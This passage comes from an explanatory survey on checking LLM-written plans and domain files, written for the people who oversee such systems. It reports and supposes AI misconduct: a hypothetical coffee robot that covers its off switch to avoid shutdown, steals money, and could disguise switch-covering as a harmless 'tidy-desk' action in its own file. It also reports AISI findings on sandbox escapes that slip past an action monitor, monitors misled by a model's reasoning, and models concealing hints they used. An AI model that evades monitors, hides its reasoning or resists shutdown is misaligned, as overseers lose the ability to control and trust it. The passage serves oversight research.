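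Hu and colleagues examined errors by hand and found that most came from missing preconditions or effects. A missing precondition often shows up when the robot tries to carry out the plan, but a missing effect may not. For example, if a language model omits the fact that taking the key removes it from its hook, the coffee plan still works, but the file wrongly implies that a colleague can still unlock the meeting room.

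Asking a language model to look for such errors did not work well in this study. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately judged files that Claude had written, and their agreement was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A fact can also be lost when a language model simplifies an existing file. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite domains at a higher level, for example by merging entering a username and entering a password into a single action, "log in". They used VAL and a planner to look for errors, but also needed human experts to judge the results. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room, and more when it had to merge sequences or alternatives. It was better at simplifying actions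 than at simplifying the facts that go with them, and an overseer needs those facts to know what a plan does to other people.

These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher. A higher-scoring model would be less likely to write a wrong file, but a validator would still accept a wrong file.

### How well they write plans

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thoughtlessness* that step-by-step written reasoning was a poor method for planning. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, showed that it could work well after suitable training. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, has two phases. The model first studies correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each one succeeds or fails. It then writes its own plans as chains of state, action and next state. VAL checks each step, and the researchers use the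 results to train the model further.

They tested the trained models on 100 new problems in each of three domains, without feedback from VAL. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the share of valid plans was as follows.

| Domain | Before training | Trained on "valid" or "invalid" | Trained on specific errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Logistics | 11% | 72% | 79% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 49% | 64% |

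Mystery Blocksworld replaces the usual names in Blocksworld with obscure ones, which makes no difference to an ordinary planner. The trained model did much worse with the obscure names, which suggests that it relied partly on what the words mean.

La Malfa and colleagues give results for newer models, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
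|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

Gemini 3 Flash was so accurate on its own that the planner made no real difference. GPT-5.4 needed the planner for the two renamed domains, but got no help from it with trips, where it had to fit visits to several cities around the available direct flights. La Malfa and colleagues regard trip planning as a problem of satisfying constraints rather than planning a long series of actions. Another language model judged the answers. Such judges can be unreliable, but Gemini's 98% makes it unlikely that the judge alone explains GPT-5.4's score.

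Unexecutable plans are therefore becoming a smaller problem, at least on standard tests. Verma and colleagues add that external checking protects against reasoning that sounds plausible but is inconsistent, since VAL confirms each step. That holds for the written steps, but VAL cannot check whether the model used them to choose its plan.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied this question with models small enough to control completely. They trained each one from scratch, usually on 500,000 mazes, to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a trace of a search for the path, and the path itself.

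The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps still needed. The trace records each cell A* adds to the list and each one it finishes exploring. A checking program can therefore replay a model's trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall, finishes exploring a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

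The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with a trace from a different one. These traces had the right format but no connection to the problem. The table shows results on new mazes of the same type as the training mazes.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
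| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained on swapped traces wrote irrelevant traces themselves, but then found the right path at least as often as models trained on correct traces. On one unfamiliar type of maze, a model trained on swapped traces was right 95% of the time, compared with 62% for the model trained on correct ones. When the training data mixed the two kinds, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share increased. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning.

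Even a model trained only on correct traces was less reliable on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, it found a correct path in 16% of the hardest mazes, and only about half of those paths came with a valid trace.

Further reinforcement learning that rewarded success did not reliably make traces more valid. On the mazes with random walls, it raised the share of correct paths from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. On the mazes without loops, the share of valid traces stayed at about 98%. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, suggests this is because most training of this kind rewards the final answer and ignores the text before it.

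These experiments show that a model can reach a correct answer without a valid trace, but not that it ignores the valid traces it writes. A researcher could test whether it does by altering a trace halfway through and seeing whether the answer changes. The traces must have some effect, since the model trained without them solved only 10% of the mazes. The models were tiny by current standards, but fine-tuning a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters gave largely similar results.

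A valid trace that had no influence on the behaviour is more worrying for an overseer. For example, a robot that also has the goal of keeping the key could write down the ordinary robot's justification for the coffee plan.

An overseer can remove part of this doubt by having a separate program carry out the written plan and giving the language model no other way to act. The plan then determines the behaviour, however it was produced. But the model might still have had an unstated reason for preferring this plan. If it also wrote the domain file, it could have left out actions, such as asking a colleague to pay, that would have led the planner to a different plan.

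### Reasoning that models do not write down

Written reasoning is most useful to an overseer when a model cannot solve the problem without it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

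The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 gives AISI's main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Tests on a wider range of tasks support the same conclusion. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without a chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and the equivalent figure for frontier models had roughly doubled every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeats the test and puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything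 in the test. The original study forecast that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

The coffee errand, with its ten facts and seven steps, is far below this limit. A capable model could work out the whole plan, and also notice that covering its off switch would help, without writing down either.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

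Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which it refused, and the model was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

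A monitor can miss more violations when it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why or given the number of records, so the result may not generalise. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

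If a persuasive justification did mislead the monitor, a formal checker would have an advantage, because it performs the same calculation however convincing the text around the plan is.

Exame also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, so such omissions do not prove that the written reasoning was irrelevant. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

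### Further questions about a valid plan

Suppose an overseer writes an accurate domain file, a language model writes the plan, and a separate program carries it out. A validator accepts the seven-step coffee plan after confirming that all 14 preconditions are true when the robot needs them and that `coffee-delivered` is true at the end.

Suppose the file also contains three actions from earlier examples: hanging the key back on its hook, covering the off switch, and taking money from a colleague's purse. The validator accepts each of the following plans, but other programs can check them further. The score for blocked goals uses the same weights as before: 0.3 for the meeting room, 0.1 for the money in the cupboard, and 0.6 for the stapler.

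| Plan | Steps the coffee doesn't need | Facts that another plan avoids | Blocked goals | Switch ever covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the money and keep the key | none | having the key, open cupboard | 0.4 | no |
| Fetch the money and return the key | return key | having the key, open cupboard | 0.1 | no |
| Cover the switch, fetch the money and keep the key | cover switch | having the key, open cupboard, covered switch | 0.4 | yes |
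| Take money from the purse | none | none | 0 | no |

A program finds unneeded steps by deleting one step at a time and replaying the rest. It has to start again after each successful deletion, because opening a drawer seems necessary until the program deletes the step of taking a spare key out of it. This test flags covering the switch, but it also flags the considerate step of returning the key. It can also miss self-preservation. In the earlier 70-minute errand with a shutdown after 60 minutes, it would not flag covering the switch, because that step is necessary to finish the errand.

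Landmarks show whether the robot could have reached its goal without a given resource. Here the purse offers another source of money, so having the key is no longer a landmark. A checker that flagged every avoidable fact would therefore flag fetching the money and pass the theft. The landmark query is useful for finding resources that a task does not require, but it does not show which of several means is acceptable.

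The score for blocked goals identifies the plan that leaves a colleague locked out of the meeting room. But the theft gets a perfect score, because nobody listed the purse owner's goals. The score is the same whether the robot returns the key before or after its trip to the café.

A forbidden condition can tell these two apart. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) call it an *avoid condition*: a formula that must be false in every state the plan passes through. The 1998 version of PDDL had safety constraints, but those applied to the end of a plan. To stop the robot from taking the key out of the office, an overseer could forbid this combination:

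```
(and (has-key) (at-café))
```

A checker tests the formula in the initial state and after each step. It rejects the plans in which the robot keeps the key or returns it only after the trip. It accepts the plan in which the robot hangs up the key before leaving. A planner can use the same formula during its search so that it never proposes a plan that breaks the rule.

A checker can test only for forbidden conditions that somebody has thought of. None of the four queries in the table flags what the robot does with the purse. An overseer who foresaw the theft could add a fact recording that the robot had opened the purse and then forbid it, but that would not catch a different theft that nobody foresaw.

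The queries also differ in how much computation they need. Replaying a plan, deleting steps and testing a forbidden condition are quick. Checking for landmarks and blocked goals can require solving new planning problems, which may be harder than anything the language model had to do.

All of this assumes that the overseer wrote the file. If the language model wrote it, it could describe covering the switch as an action called `tidy-desk` whose only effect is `desk-tidy`. The forbidden condition would then never apply. Deleting steps would still reveal that the action was unnecessary for the coffee, but few overseers would be alarmed by an unneeded step that appears only to tidy the desk.

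### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Another approach infers what a system must know about the world from its behaviour rather than from what it writes. The best-known result of this kind is in *General agents need world models* (2025), by researchers in the Causal Incentives Working Group. As Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) summarise it in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, then somebody with access to its policy can recover an approximate description of how actions change its environment.

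An overseer can estimate how reliable the robot thinks the café's coffee machine is by offering the robot a series of bets. For each k, the overseer gives the robot a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways: in 100 attempts to buy coffee, more than k succeed, or at most k do. The robot must choose one way before it starts. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 onwards, it is acting as if each attempt has about a 90% chance of success. The overseer can repeat this for other actions to build a table of transition probabilities without reading anything the robot has written.

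The theorem makes demanding assumptions: the agent must accept new goals on request and do well on all of them, and the overseer must know that it does. The goals are expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens and when. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural, and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Other researchers have since extended the result to policies that involve chance and environments the agent can only partly observe.

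An overseer worried about misaligned aims has another problem, because the method relies on the agent pursuing whatever goal it is given. An agent with its own goal might choose its bets to mislead the overseer.

Harwood and colleagues ask how much one can learn from an agent that is optimal for just one reward function. Their environment has n states and m actions, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Before seeing the policy, an observer treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The researchers prove that learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

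n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, and for discounted, averaged or finite totals.

The proof uses a swap similar to the one behind the theorems about POWER. Suppose one policy takes action b in some state where another takes action c. For every environment in which the first policy is best, swapping the effects of b and c in that state produces an environment in which the second is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. With two states and two actions, there are four policies, so learning which one is optimal rules out three-quarters of the environments and provides two bits of information.

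The coffee problem has 12 reachable states and 7 actions. For an environment of that size, the formula gives about 34 bits, but a full description takes 924 independent probabilities, 11 for each combination of state and action. An optimal policy for a single goal therefore reveals something about the world, but far too little to reconstruct a planning file. The 34-bit figure is only illustrative, because the observer starts by assigning zero probability to worlds in which every action has one certain result, as in plain STRIPS.

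Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores this information, so their result doesn't identify anything inside a language model that an overseer could read. The calculation also requires knowing the agent's reward function, which an overseer may be trying to discover. For example, seeing a robot fetch money is evidence that coffee costs money only if we already know that the robot wants coffee.

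A recovered model could still help an overseer check a file that the agent wrote. Suppose that covering the switch has no effect on the risk of shutdown in the robot's file, but the robot's bets imply that it expects fewer shutdowns when the switch is covered. If the robot pursued the goals in those bets, as the theorem assumes, the overseer would know that the file omits something that affects the robot's choices.
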